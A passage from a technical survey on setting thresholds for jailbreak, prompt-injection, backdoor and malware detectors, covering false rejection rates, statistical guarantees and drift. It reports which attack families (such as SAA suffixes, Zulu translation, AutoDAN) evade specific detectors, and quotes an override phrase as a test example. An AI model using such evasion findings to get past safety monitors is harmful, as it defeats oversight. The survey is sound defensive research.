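| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 473 | 1 | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

Showing a lower FRR takes many more clean inputs. To show an FRR below 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reported for harmless queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an operator would need 5,990 clean inputs with no rejections.

The quantile rule is unreliable on small samples for the same reason. With 100 clean images and a target of 2%, only two images lie above the threshold, so one more unusual image in the sample could move the threshold considerably. The true FRR of a threshold chosen this way averages 3%, and nine times out of ten it lies between 0.8% and 6.2%.

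These figures assume independent inputs. Ten near-copies of one message give little more information about the FRR than one copy does, and if copies appear in both the training and held-out data, the results look better than they should. Goehausen and Sousa's main results come from an ordinary random split, but as a check they also grouped prompts whose five-character sequences overlapped by at least 80% and kept each group on one side of the split.

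### Why a search needs a separate test set

A measured error rate depends partly on which inputs happen to be in the held-out set, and searching for a threshold tends to select one that did better on that set by chance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits this effect for the false rejection rate (FRR). With n independent clean inputs, the probability that the measured and true FRR differ by more than ε at one or more thresholds is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For n = 1,000, the measured FRR is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the true FRR at every threshold, with 95% confidence.

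Since the bound covers every threshold at once, it also holds for one the operator picked after seeing the results. But an uncertainty of 4.3 percentage points is far too large for a gate that should reject no more than 1% of clean inputs. Reducing it to half a point would take about 74,000 clean inputs.

Some gates use several thresholds, so the search covers combinations of them. If the operator fixes a list of m combinations in advance, the corresponding limit at 95% confidence is √(ln(2m/0.05)/(2n)). With n = 1,000, this limit is 8.0 percentage points for 10,000 combinations and 9.4 for 1.3 million. A longer list adds little uncertainty compared with having too few inputs.

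Typical errors are smaller than these limits, and the operator can measure them directly on a separate test set. The operator therefore needs three separate datasets to train the gate, set the threshold and test the result. With the quantile rule, the FRR on the inputs used to set the threshold always equals the target, so it isn't evidence that the gate will meet the target on new inputs. The test set must also not be used for later adjustments, so an operator who changes the threshold after a bad test result needs a new test set.

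Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge this problem in some of their comparisons with competing products, where they adjusted their threshold to match a competitor's FRR on the same prompts they then used to measure F1. They note that this slightly overstates their results. They describe the choice of their main threshold in two ways. In one passage they say they searched over the predictions that also produce the main results, and in another they say the threshold came from separate validation data. If the first description is correct, the FRR of 1.0% shows only that the search kept the FRR within its set limit.

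### Thresholds with a guarantee

An operator who wants an FRR of at most 5% might choose the lowest threshold that rejects no more than 5% of the held-out clean inputs. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 clean inputs. The true FRR was below 5% for only about half of them, because a sample estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high. Averaging the FRR over five parts of the data did not help.

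Their alternative follows an approach that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed for testing hypotheses, which limits one error and then makes the other as small as possible. The operator chooses the limit α and a small probability δ of exceeding it. Sort the n clean scores from lowest to highest and consider the k-th as the threshold. Its true FRR is above α only if at least k of the n scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of the clean distribution. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

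Σ C(n, j)(1 − α)ʲαⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n inputs. The operator takes the smallest k for which this sum is at most δ. The method works with any score and does not assume bell curves.

With 1,000 clean inputs, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 996. The gate then rejects four of the held-out inputs, as in the table above, whereas the plain quantile rule would reject ten. This safety margin lets more attacks through. In the bell-curve example, the gate catches 37% of attacks at an FRR of 0.4%, compared with 50% at an FRR of 1%. With 10,000 clean inputs, the operator can aim for an FRR of 0.83% and catch about 47%.

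With fewer than 299 clean inputs, the method cannot guarantee an FRR below 1% at 95% confidence, even if the threshold is the highest score in the sample. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that if the highest score does not give the guarantee, no lower threshold can. Tong and colleagues suggest accepting a higher α or δ in that case. Training the detector on more data may help it catch more attacks, but the guarantee depends only on the clean inputs set aside for the threshold.

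Mislabelled data can also distort the threshold. If 1% of the supposedly clean inputs are attacks, their high scores push the threshold up. In the bell-curve example, the quantile rule with a 1% target then produces a true FRR of about 0.6% and catches 42% of attacks instead of 50%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower score from the sorted list, while keeping the true FRR below the limit with high probability.

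For gates with more than one threshold, *Learn then Test* (2021) offers a more general method. For each candidate set of thresholds, the operator tests the hypothesis that the FRR is above the limit. The operator keeps the candidates for which the data rule this out and may choose any of them, such as the one that detects the most attacks. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality or the distribution of its data.

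Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the operator has to correct for the number of candidates, for example by dividing δ by it. With 1,000 clean inputs, a 1% limit and 100 candidates, a candidate then passes only if it rejects at most one input. A better method works for a single threshold, because raising the threshold can never increase the FRR. The operator starts with the highest candidate and works down until one fails, using the full δ each time, which again allows four rejections. Candidates with two or more thresholds have no such natural order, and their number matters more.

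Similar methods exist for systems that sort inputs into several levels of severity. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, sets the thresholds one after another and, at each level, limits the chance of placing an input in too mild a category. An operator could use it for a gate that blocks some inputs, sends others to a reviewer and lets the rest through.

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method, and it often fails in malware detection.

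### Thresholds from 2014 on apps from later years

*Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed study of this problem. It describes Transcendent, a system that rejects a malware classifier's predictions when they are likely to be wrong, so that an analyst can examine the app instead. Transcendent improves on Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017. Transcend's evaluation had combined apps from two separate collections, which made the newer malware look unusually different from the older malware and therefore easier to reject. Barbero and colleagues used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps, all from one archive and dating from January 2014 to December 2018.

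The underlying classifier, Drebin, draws a boundary between benign and malicious apps based on features such as the permissions they request. Transcendent gives each prediction a credibility, which is the share of earlier apps in the predicted class that lie at least as close to the boundary as the new app. A credibility of 0.03 means that only 3% of those apps were at least as close. Transcendent rejects a prediction if its credibility is too low.

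"Benign" and "malicious" predictions have separate thresholds. Barbero and colleagues search for the pair that gives the highest F1 on the accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of all apps. Without this limit, the search could achieve a high F1 by accepting only a few easy cases. The 15% limit covers benign and malicious apps together, so it is not an FRR.

Transcend searched a full grid of threshold combinations, with one threshold per class. With 100 values per threshold, two classes give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion. Transcendent instead tries random combinations and keeps the best. This works because many combinations are usually nearly as good as the best one. By the same arithmetic as before, 299 random trials have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 1% of combinations.

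To compare the two searches, Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds on one month of apps and tested them on the other 59 months.

| Search | Combinations tried | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | none | 3,529 | 19,486 | 0.95 |
| Full grid | 1,317,520 | 2,187 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Random | at most 10,000 | 3,259 | 0 | 0.99 |

They conclude that random search does equally well with a small fraction of the trials. The F1 scores support this, but random search left about 49% more false positives. These are probably malicious apps that the classifier accepted as benign, because the paper gives a recall of 92% without rejection. With 19,486 false negatives, recall could be that high only if "positive" means benign, since they would otherwise be most of the malicious apps in the collection. The paper does not state how many apps each pair of thresholds rejected,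 so the grid search's pair may have left fewer false positives just because it rejected more apps.

The main experiment used apps from 2014 to train the classifier and set the thresholds, with up to 100,000 random trials. The system was then tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018 without retraining. The experiment included three ways of choosing which earlier apps to compare with a new one. The table gives F1 averaged over the 48 months.

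| Comparison apps | All predictions | Accepted predictions | Rejected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten parts of the training data, pooled | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 |
| One separate calibration set | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| Ten calibration sets with a majority vote | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing within a year. With the first two methods, F1 on accepted predictions stayed above 0.8 for two years. With thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities, accepted predictions had an average F1 of only 0.388 to 0.532, and rejected predictions were hardly less reliable, at 0.410 to 0.426.

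The F1 of zero shows only that the classifier had caught none of the malware among the rejected apps. It doesn't measure how many benign apps the classifier had labelled correctly, so it doesn't support Barbero and colleagues' inference that the classifier would have been wrong about every rejected app. The system rejected an average of 26.45 apps a day, or about 38,600 over the four years. That is more than all the malicious apps in the collection, so at least 12,000 of the rejected apps were benign.

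The rejection rate did not stay within its 15% limit either. Rejections started near that level, about 20 apps a day on this collection, and rose every year. Barbero and colleagues consider this increase desirable as long as the rejected predictions are mostly wrong, and suggest treating it as a signal to retrain the classifier. They cite an earlier estimate that a typical company can label 80 apps a day, which is still well above the average number rejected.

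Barbero and colleagues also tried the reverse, choosing thresholds that rejected as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the 2014 data. Rejections stayed below 10%, but F1 on the accepted apps started near 0.8 and fell. The operator could choose which quantity to limit, but neither the limit on the rejection rate in the first version nor the limit on F1 in the second held after 2014. They advise treating such limits as rough guides.

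Choosing a threshold was easier when the data changed little. On PDF files collected over five weeks, the accepted predictions reached an F1 of 1.0 in most periods, and thresholds on the classifier's probabilities also worked much better than they did for the Android apps.

### Later tests on newer malware

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested Transcendent on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Unlike in the original Transcendent study, they retrained the classifiers every month on 400 newly labelled apps. Cavallaro had also worked on Transcendent.

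They also replaced the search for thresholds with a label-free version of the quantile rule. Each month, they set the threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. The search needs a representative labelled sample, and the newly labelled apps were not representative because the system had picked those with uncertain predictions.

| Classifier | F1 on all predictions | F1 on accepted predictions | Change in points |
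|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.4% | 23.1% | −7.3 |
| Drebin with Transcendent | 32.2% | 38.2% | +6.1 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 31.1% | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 45.4% | +7.0 |

DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same app features as Drebin. The results confirm that Transcendent's credibility is a better basis for rejection than the classifiers' own confidence, at least as measured by F1. Rejection lowered F1 in nine of the sixteen combinations of classifier and confidence score. But Transcendent's gain was only 6 to 7 points, compared with more than 30 in the original study, and even the accepted predictions remained poor.

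The newer apps are probably part of the reason. When Herzog and colleagues retrained DeepDrebin every month on the original 2014–2018 collection, its F1 reached 89.9%, with little decline over time. On the newer apps, every method lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points a month. The two studies also set their thresholds differently, so comparing them does not isolate a single cause.

F1 may also exaggerate how well Transcendent identifies errors. Rejecting a correct "benign" prediction does not lower F1, but rejecting a correct "malicious" one does, so a score that mostly marks "benign" predictions as uncertain has an advantage. Herzog and colleagues also measured what share of each month's errors was among the 400 most uncertain predictions. The share was slightly lower with Transcendent (26.7%) than for DeepDrebin alone (30.3%), while a random choice would have found 11.7%.

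Transcendent's ability to separate errors from correct predictions also declined faster. Between the first and last six months, the AUROC for this task fell from 0.71 to 0.61 with Transcendent and from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin alone. The monthly threshold kept the rejection rate fairly close to its 11.7% target; the four versions of Transcendent averaged 9.9% to 11.4%.

*MORPH* (2024) criticises Transcend and Transcendent for assuming that data stay the same within certain periods, when change can be gradual or more complex. The rise in rejections after 2014 is consistent with this criticism. *DRMD* (2025) trains a detector to classify and reject at the same time, which avoids setting thresholds after training. With rejection, its average F1 over time was 14.5 points higher than that of the comparison methods, though the advantage varied widely. But when Herzog and colleagues applied their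 monthly threshold to DRMD's confidence scores, rejection raised its F1 by only 0.1 points.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) contradicts the earlier finding that rejection falls mainly on malware. The study used a threshold set to reject 10% of recordings of programs' behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The same threshold rejected 37% of benign programs on recordings from a different sandbox and 39% on recordings from users' computers.

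## What happens to false rejections when legitimate inputs change?

When legitimate users or their requests change, the scores of clean inputs can rise, increasing the false rejection rate (FRR) even though the gate is the same.

### A small rise in scores has a large effect

If clean scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set for an FRR of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold lies only 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and the FRR becomes 3.4%. If they rise by a full standard deviation, the FRR becomes 9.2%.

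| FRR the operator aimed for | FRR after a rise of half a standard deviation | FRR after a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% by about five, but an FRR of 0.1% by about eighteen, so stricter FRR targets are harder to keep when traffic changes.

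The false rejection rate (FRR) can rise even if the average clean score stays the same. If clean scores become 1.5 times as spread out, perhaps because a product attracts a wider variety of users, an FRR of 1% becomes 6%. If clean scores instead fall by half a standard deviation, the FRR drops from 1% to 0.24%. Users will not complain about that, but the operator could then lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the original FRR.

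The detection rate stays the same in all these cases because neither the threshold nor the attacks' scores have changed. An operator who tests the gate with known attacks, but never with fresh clean inputs, will not notice the extra rejections.

### From curated prompts to real users

Researchers often set thresholds using curated prompts, which are written or selected to train and test language models. Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether such thresholds suit real users by combining five jailbreak detectors with four open language models.

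Four of the detectors use the model's internal activity. MTK compares a prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. GradSafe compares gradients, the changes that training on a prompt would make to the model. HiddenDetect checks for activity associated with refusals. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activity that labelled prompts produce. The fifth, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and flags passages to which a language model gives a low probability.

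The researchers applied the quantile rule with a target FRR of 5% to 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions. They then measured the FRR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real chatbot users.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
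| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK rejected 2.3 to 5.4 times as many real users' prompts as intended. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations in the scores would be enough to cause this. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target for false rejections.

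A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the FRR above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 combinations in the table exceed that. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FRR stayed below that produced by the Dolly threshold, so the small sample does not explain the gap. Unlabelled jailbreaks among the real prompts do not explain it either, since removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

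MTK and the linear probe missed the target partly because both use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. Other Dolly prompts therefore receive unusually low scores, and a threshold based on them is too low for prompts from other sources. GradSafe and windowed perplexity do not use Dolly in this way, but they also missed the target on all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

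### Resetting the threshold lowers detection

Resetting the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's FRR on other ToxicChat prompts back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered detection. The linear probe's average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The higher detection rates had depended on rejecting far more real users' prompts than intended. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the one case where the Dolly threshold had been too high for ToxicChat, and resetting it raised average detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

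With the new thresholds, MTK missed most attacks from some families, even where its AUROC was high.

| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (a fixed template and an odd string of characters) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved templates) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
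| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |

Most SAA attacks on Llama-2 score just below the threshold, so the gate detects only 11.4% of them at an FRR of 5.4%. If scores were bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 72% at an FRR of 5%. Lowering the threshold slightly raises detection to 100% and the FRR to 7.6%. Conversely, if clean scores rise a little and the operator raises the threshold to compensate, the gate may stop catching an entire family of attacks.

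The released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the odd string at the end of the prompts, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3.

At a stricter target of 1%, none of the four detectors that read internal activity caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962 on Llama-3, but caught only 17.4% of attacks there. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, but its average over all attack families was between 8.5% and 17.1%.

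### Changing the examples inside a detector

The scores of clean inputs can also change because the operator updates the detector. MTK depends on 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the language model, it ranks all of them by their similarity to the new prompt and takes the average rank of the k most similar harmless ones. If m_j malicious examples rank ahead of the j-th harmless one, this average is

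(k + 1)/2 + (m_1 + … + m_k)/k.

MTK then scores how unusual the sequence of averages is across the layers. A different set of examples changes the ranks, and therefore the scores of both clean inputs and attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold to give an FRR of 5%. The table gives averages over three sets of examples.

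| Model | SAA detection before | SAA detection after | Other families before | Other families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

In a control, ordinary malicious prompts replaced the 200 SAA-style examples. SAA detection stayed below 1% on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the SAA-style examples caused the improvement there. Those examples also reduced detection of the other families on these two models. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families to 55.5%, so the SAA-style examples did not cause that drop. On Mistral, adding the SAA-style examples worsened detection for every group in the table.

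Random changes can have equally large effects. With the test prompts fixed and new sets of examples drawn at random, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Among 50 complete random configurations for each model, the published one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. A typical configuration would therefore do worse than the published one.

### When users bring a new task

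Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) measured in *SpecGuard* how the scores of harmless queries depend on the task. SpecGuard is designed to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a secret trigger. It scores the answer during generation, so it acts later than a gate on the input, but it also needs a threshold.

SpecGuard relies on speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens (words or parts of words), and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If the large model gives token x the probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the chance of acceptance is

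Σ min(p(x), q(x)), summed over all tokens.

The chance of acceptance is 1 if the two models agree completely and 0 if they have no likely token in common. When a trigger changes the large model's behaviour, a clean draft model usually fails to predict the new output and acceptance drops. SpecGuard therefore treats low acceptance as suspicious.

Acceptance also varies between harmless tasks, averaging about 0.83 on school mathematics problems but only 0.68 on summaries of news articles. The next step in a calculation is often predictable, while a summary can continue in many ways. If an operator set the threshold just below the normal range for mathematics, SpecGuard would flag many ordinary summaries.

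The AUROC was 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for mathematics, 0.965 for programming and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that a change of task shifts the appropriate threshold but doesn't weaken the signal, and they advise setting the threshold on traffic that represents the intended use. Their conclusion fits the first three tasks, but the signal is weaker for summaries. With bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.874 would mean catching about 24% of triggered queries at an FRR of 1%.

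Averaging acceptance over several queries restored nearly perfect separation for summaries. But this works only if the attacker triggers the backdoor repeatedly, because a single triggered query barely changes the average of many harmless ones.

### New kinds of images

Image detectors have the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, which detects altered images in the input to models that process both images and text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. SAEgis selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with clean ones. It scores a new image by counting how many of these features are active in each part of the image and averaging the counts.

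The study compares SAEgis with a simpler detector that checks whether the model's internal activity on an image is closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones. Both detectors use 100 clean images to set a threshold for a false rejection rate of 2%. The test then uses 100 clean and 100 attacked images, either from the same collection or from a different one, such as medical images instead of everyday photographs.

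| Detector (three layers combined) | Precision, same collection | Precision, different collection | Detection rate, different collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler detector | 97.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% |
| SAEgis | 97.7% | 93.1% | 96.2% |

Because half of the test images were attacks, a precision of 71% can correspond to a high FRR. In one test, the simpler detector caught all 100 attacked images with a precision of 69.9%, so it must have flagged 143 images, including 43 of the 100 clean ones. The same calculation for all twelve combinations of collections and attacks gives an average FRR of about 47% for the simpler detector and 8% for SAEgis. SAEgis transfers much better, but on average it still rejects four times as many clean images as intended, and in its worst case it rejects 22% of them.

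The direction of the change is hard to predict. One test moved a single-layer version of SAEgis from everyday photographs to medical images. When its features had been selected using one type of attack, clean medical images activated more of them than the photographs had, and the detector rejected 41 out of 100 clean images. With features selected using another attack, the medical images activated fewer. The detector then rejected only one clean image but missed 34% of the attacks because the threshold was too high.

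### Clean inputs that resemble attacks

Some clean inputs get high scores because they resemble attacks. A security trainer may quote a prompt injection to explain it, and a developer may ask for help with a chatbot's instructions. To measure this problem, Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about such subjects. They selected 872 from public collections by topic and wrote the other 600. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

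Three detectors were trained on the same data. One counts words and word pairs, and the other two adapt the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The table shows each detector's false rejection rate (FRR) at a threshold of 0.5, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Security-related, from public collections | Security-related, written for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
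| Word counts | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

All three detectors had an F1 above 96% on the ordinary test data. These data contain few difficult prompts, so the high F1 is weak evidence of how well the detectors handle prompts from people who work on security.

Moving the threshold helps little because the detectors no longer separate these inputs well from attacks. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9, so most of the wrongly rejected prompts were far from the threshold. Shire and Kim tried thresholds across the whole scale and kept those with an F1 of at least 95%. Even the best of these left an average FRR on the public prompts of 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

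Vocabulary is part of the reason. A simple list of forbidden phrases caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts. The word-count detector gave a score of 0.717 to a question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Phrasing matters too. DeBERTa rejected 59.1% of the public prompts with explicit instructions, such as "act as a…", compared with 24.7% of the other public prompts.

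Rejection rates also differed between collections. DeBERTa rejected 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations, but only 4.7% of those from Dolly. In the study of jailbreak detectors, thresholds set on Dolly were too low for real users. An operator who tested a gate only on Dolly would get a misleadingly low FRR, even after filtering for difficult topics.

Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data, in the same style as the test prompts they had written. This greatly reduced false rejections of the written test prompts but helped much less with prompts from public collections. DeBERTa's FRR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the written prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of added prompts between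 100 and 419 made no consistent difference to the FRR on public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts that resemble the public collections, which might work better.

The effect on DeBERTa's overall FRR depends on how many clean inputs resemble the public security-related prompts. If 2% do and the rest are ordinary, the overall FRR is 1.8%. If half do, as might happen with a product aimed at security staff, it is 16%.

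*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports similar differences for existing prompt-injection detectors. The study set each detector's threshold for an FRR of 1% on ordinary prompts and then kept it fixed. One of the four detectors was Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model instructed to look for injections. The prompts in the last column are harmless but contain words typical of attacks.

| Detector | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak test | Emails and tables | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
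|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger version | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller version | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

ProtectAI-v2 stayed close to its target false rejection rate on one new kind of input but rejected 40% or more of two others, so a threshold that works on one kind of traffic may fail on another. On emails and tables, its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The larger version of Prompt-Guard-2 has a threshold of only 0.004 because nearly all ordinary prompts score close to zero, so a clean input can cross the threshold with a score that still looks negligible.

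### Who bears the extra rejections

A low overall FRR can hide a much higher FRR in a small group. Suppose 5% of users write in a way that raises their scores by two standard deviations. If the threshold was set for an FRR of 1%, the gate rejects 37% of their inputs, but the overall FRR rises only to 2.8%. People whose writing is rare in the sample used to set the threshold are most at risk, because their scores had little influence on it.

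False rejections are sometimes concentrated in one professional field. The word-count detector from Shire and Kim rejected 25.2% of harmless legal texts but at most 1.2% of medical, financial and programming texts. DistilBERT also rejected about 25% of the legal texts on average, although the rate varied widely between training runs.

A change of dialect can also raise the FRR. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that check requests to image generators. They used a language model to rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions from standard American English into five other varieties of English. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the FRR of one filter, NSFW-T, was 15.6% for the originals, 32.4% for African American English and 43.8% for Chicano English. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard American English and 0.69 in African American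 English.

Random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain it. But the FRR for Indian English was almost the same as for the originals, and for Jamaican English it was only 8.0%. Other filters behaved differently. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, rarely rejected harmless descriptions but missed more harmful ones in African American and Jamaican English. These results come from machine-generated imitations of dialects, and real speakers may write differently. Retraining NSFW-T on equal amounts of each variety removed the disparity.

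Changing the threshold doesn't remove a gap in false rejection rates between groups if one group's harmless text scores higher throughout the range. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity model's scores for harmless posts in African American English and standard American English. The false rejection rate was higher for African American English at every threshold except the extremes.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested moderation systems in eleven languages on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and found large differences between languages. One classifier's typical score for these sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the same threshold of 0.5, it rejected 41.9% of the French sentences and 57.8% of the Portuguese ones. But it missed more hateful statements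 without slurs in French (54.3%) than in Portuguese (24.6%).

A separate threshold for each language could equalise the FRR, but this classifier's AUROC was only between 0.52 and 0.64, so reducing false rejections in Portuguese would mean missing many more attacks in that language. The FRR alone can also be misleading about which language's users are worst off. One small guard model rejected 22.7% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin script, its lowest rate for any language, but it missed 72.1% of the hateful statements.

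Comparisons between many groups exaggerate differences when the samples are small. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system has the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 inputs per language will, on average, show a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. With 400 inputs per language, the gap is 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results between languages many times to see how large a gap chance would produce, then comparing the measured gap with that.

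Differences in the test sentences can also exaggerate a gap between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that a classifier built on the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Among sentences with the same wording, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the thirteen wrongly flagged statements contained slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included such statements for only some groups. Much of the measured gap therefore came from the choice of sentences, but a gate using this classifier would still block people who use those words among themselves.

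## What happens to detection when attacks differ from those tested?

An operator measures a gate's detection rate on known attacks, but later attacks may use other tricks or arrive inside other kinds of text. If the later attacks score lower, the gate misses more of them while its false rejection rate (FRR) stays the same. Suppose scores form bell curves and the gate catches 90% of known attacks at an FRR of 1%. It would catch 61% of attacks that score one standard deviation lower on average, and 24% of attacks that score two lower. The operator may not notice the change, because a missed attack may leave no trace, whereas wrongly rejected users complain.

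Nobody designed the attacks in this section to defeat the particular gate under test. An attacker who does so can reduce detection further.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Researchers usually train a detector on a mixture of public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, and the Enron collection contains ordinary office emails. A detector can therefore classify a text correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. If every email in the training data is harmless, the detector can learn to treat the layout of an email as a sign that the text is harmless, even though an attacker can put a prompt injection in an email. Researchers call a feature like this layout a shortcut.

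The usual test holds out a random part of each dataset. It does not expose shortcuts, because the test prompts have the same dataset-specific features as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

Fomin (2026) compared the two tests in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a linear probe that reads a language model's internal activity at the end of the user's message.

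| Language model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that AUROC dropped by 0.080 to 0.165, although the drop calculated from the rounded figures for the smallest model is slightly larger. The drop also varied greatly between datasets. The next table shows the Llama detector's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

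| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |

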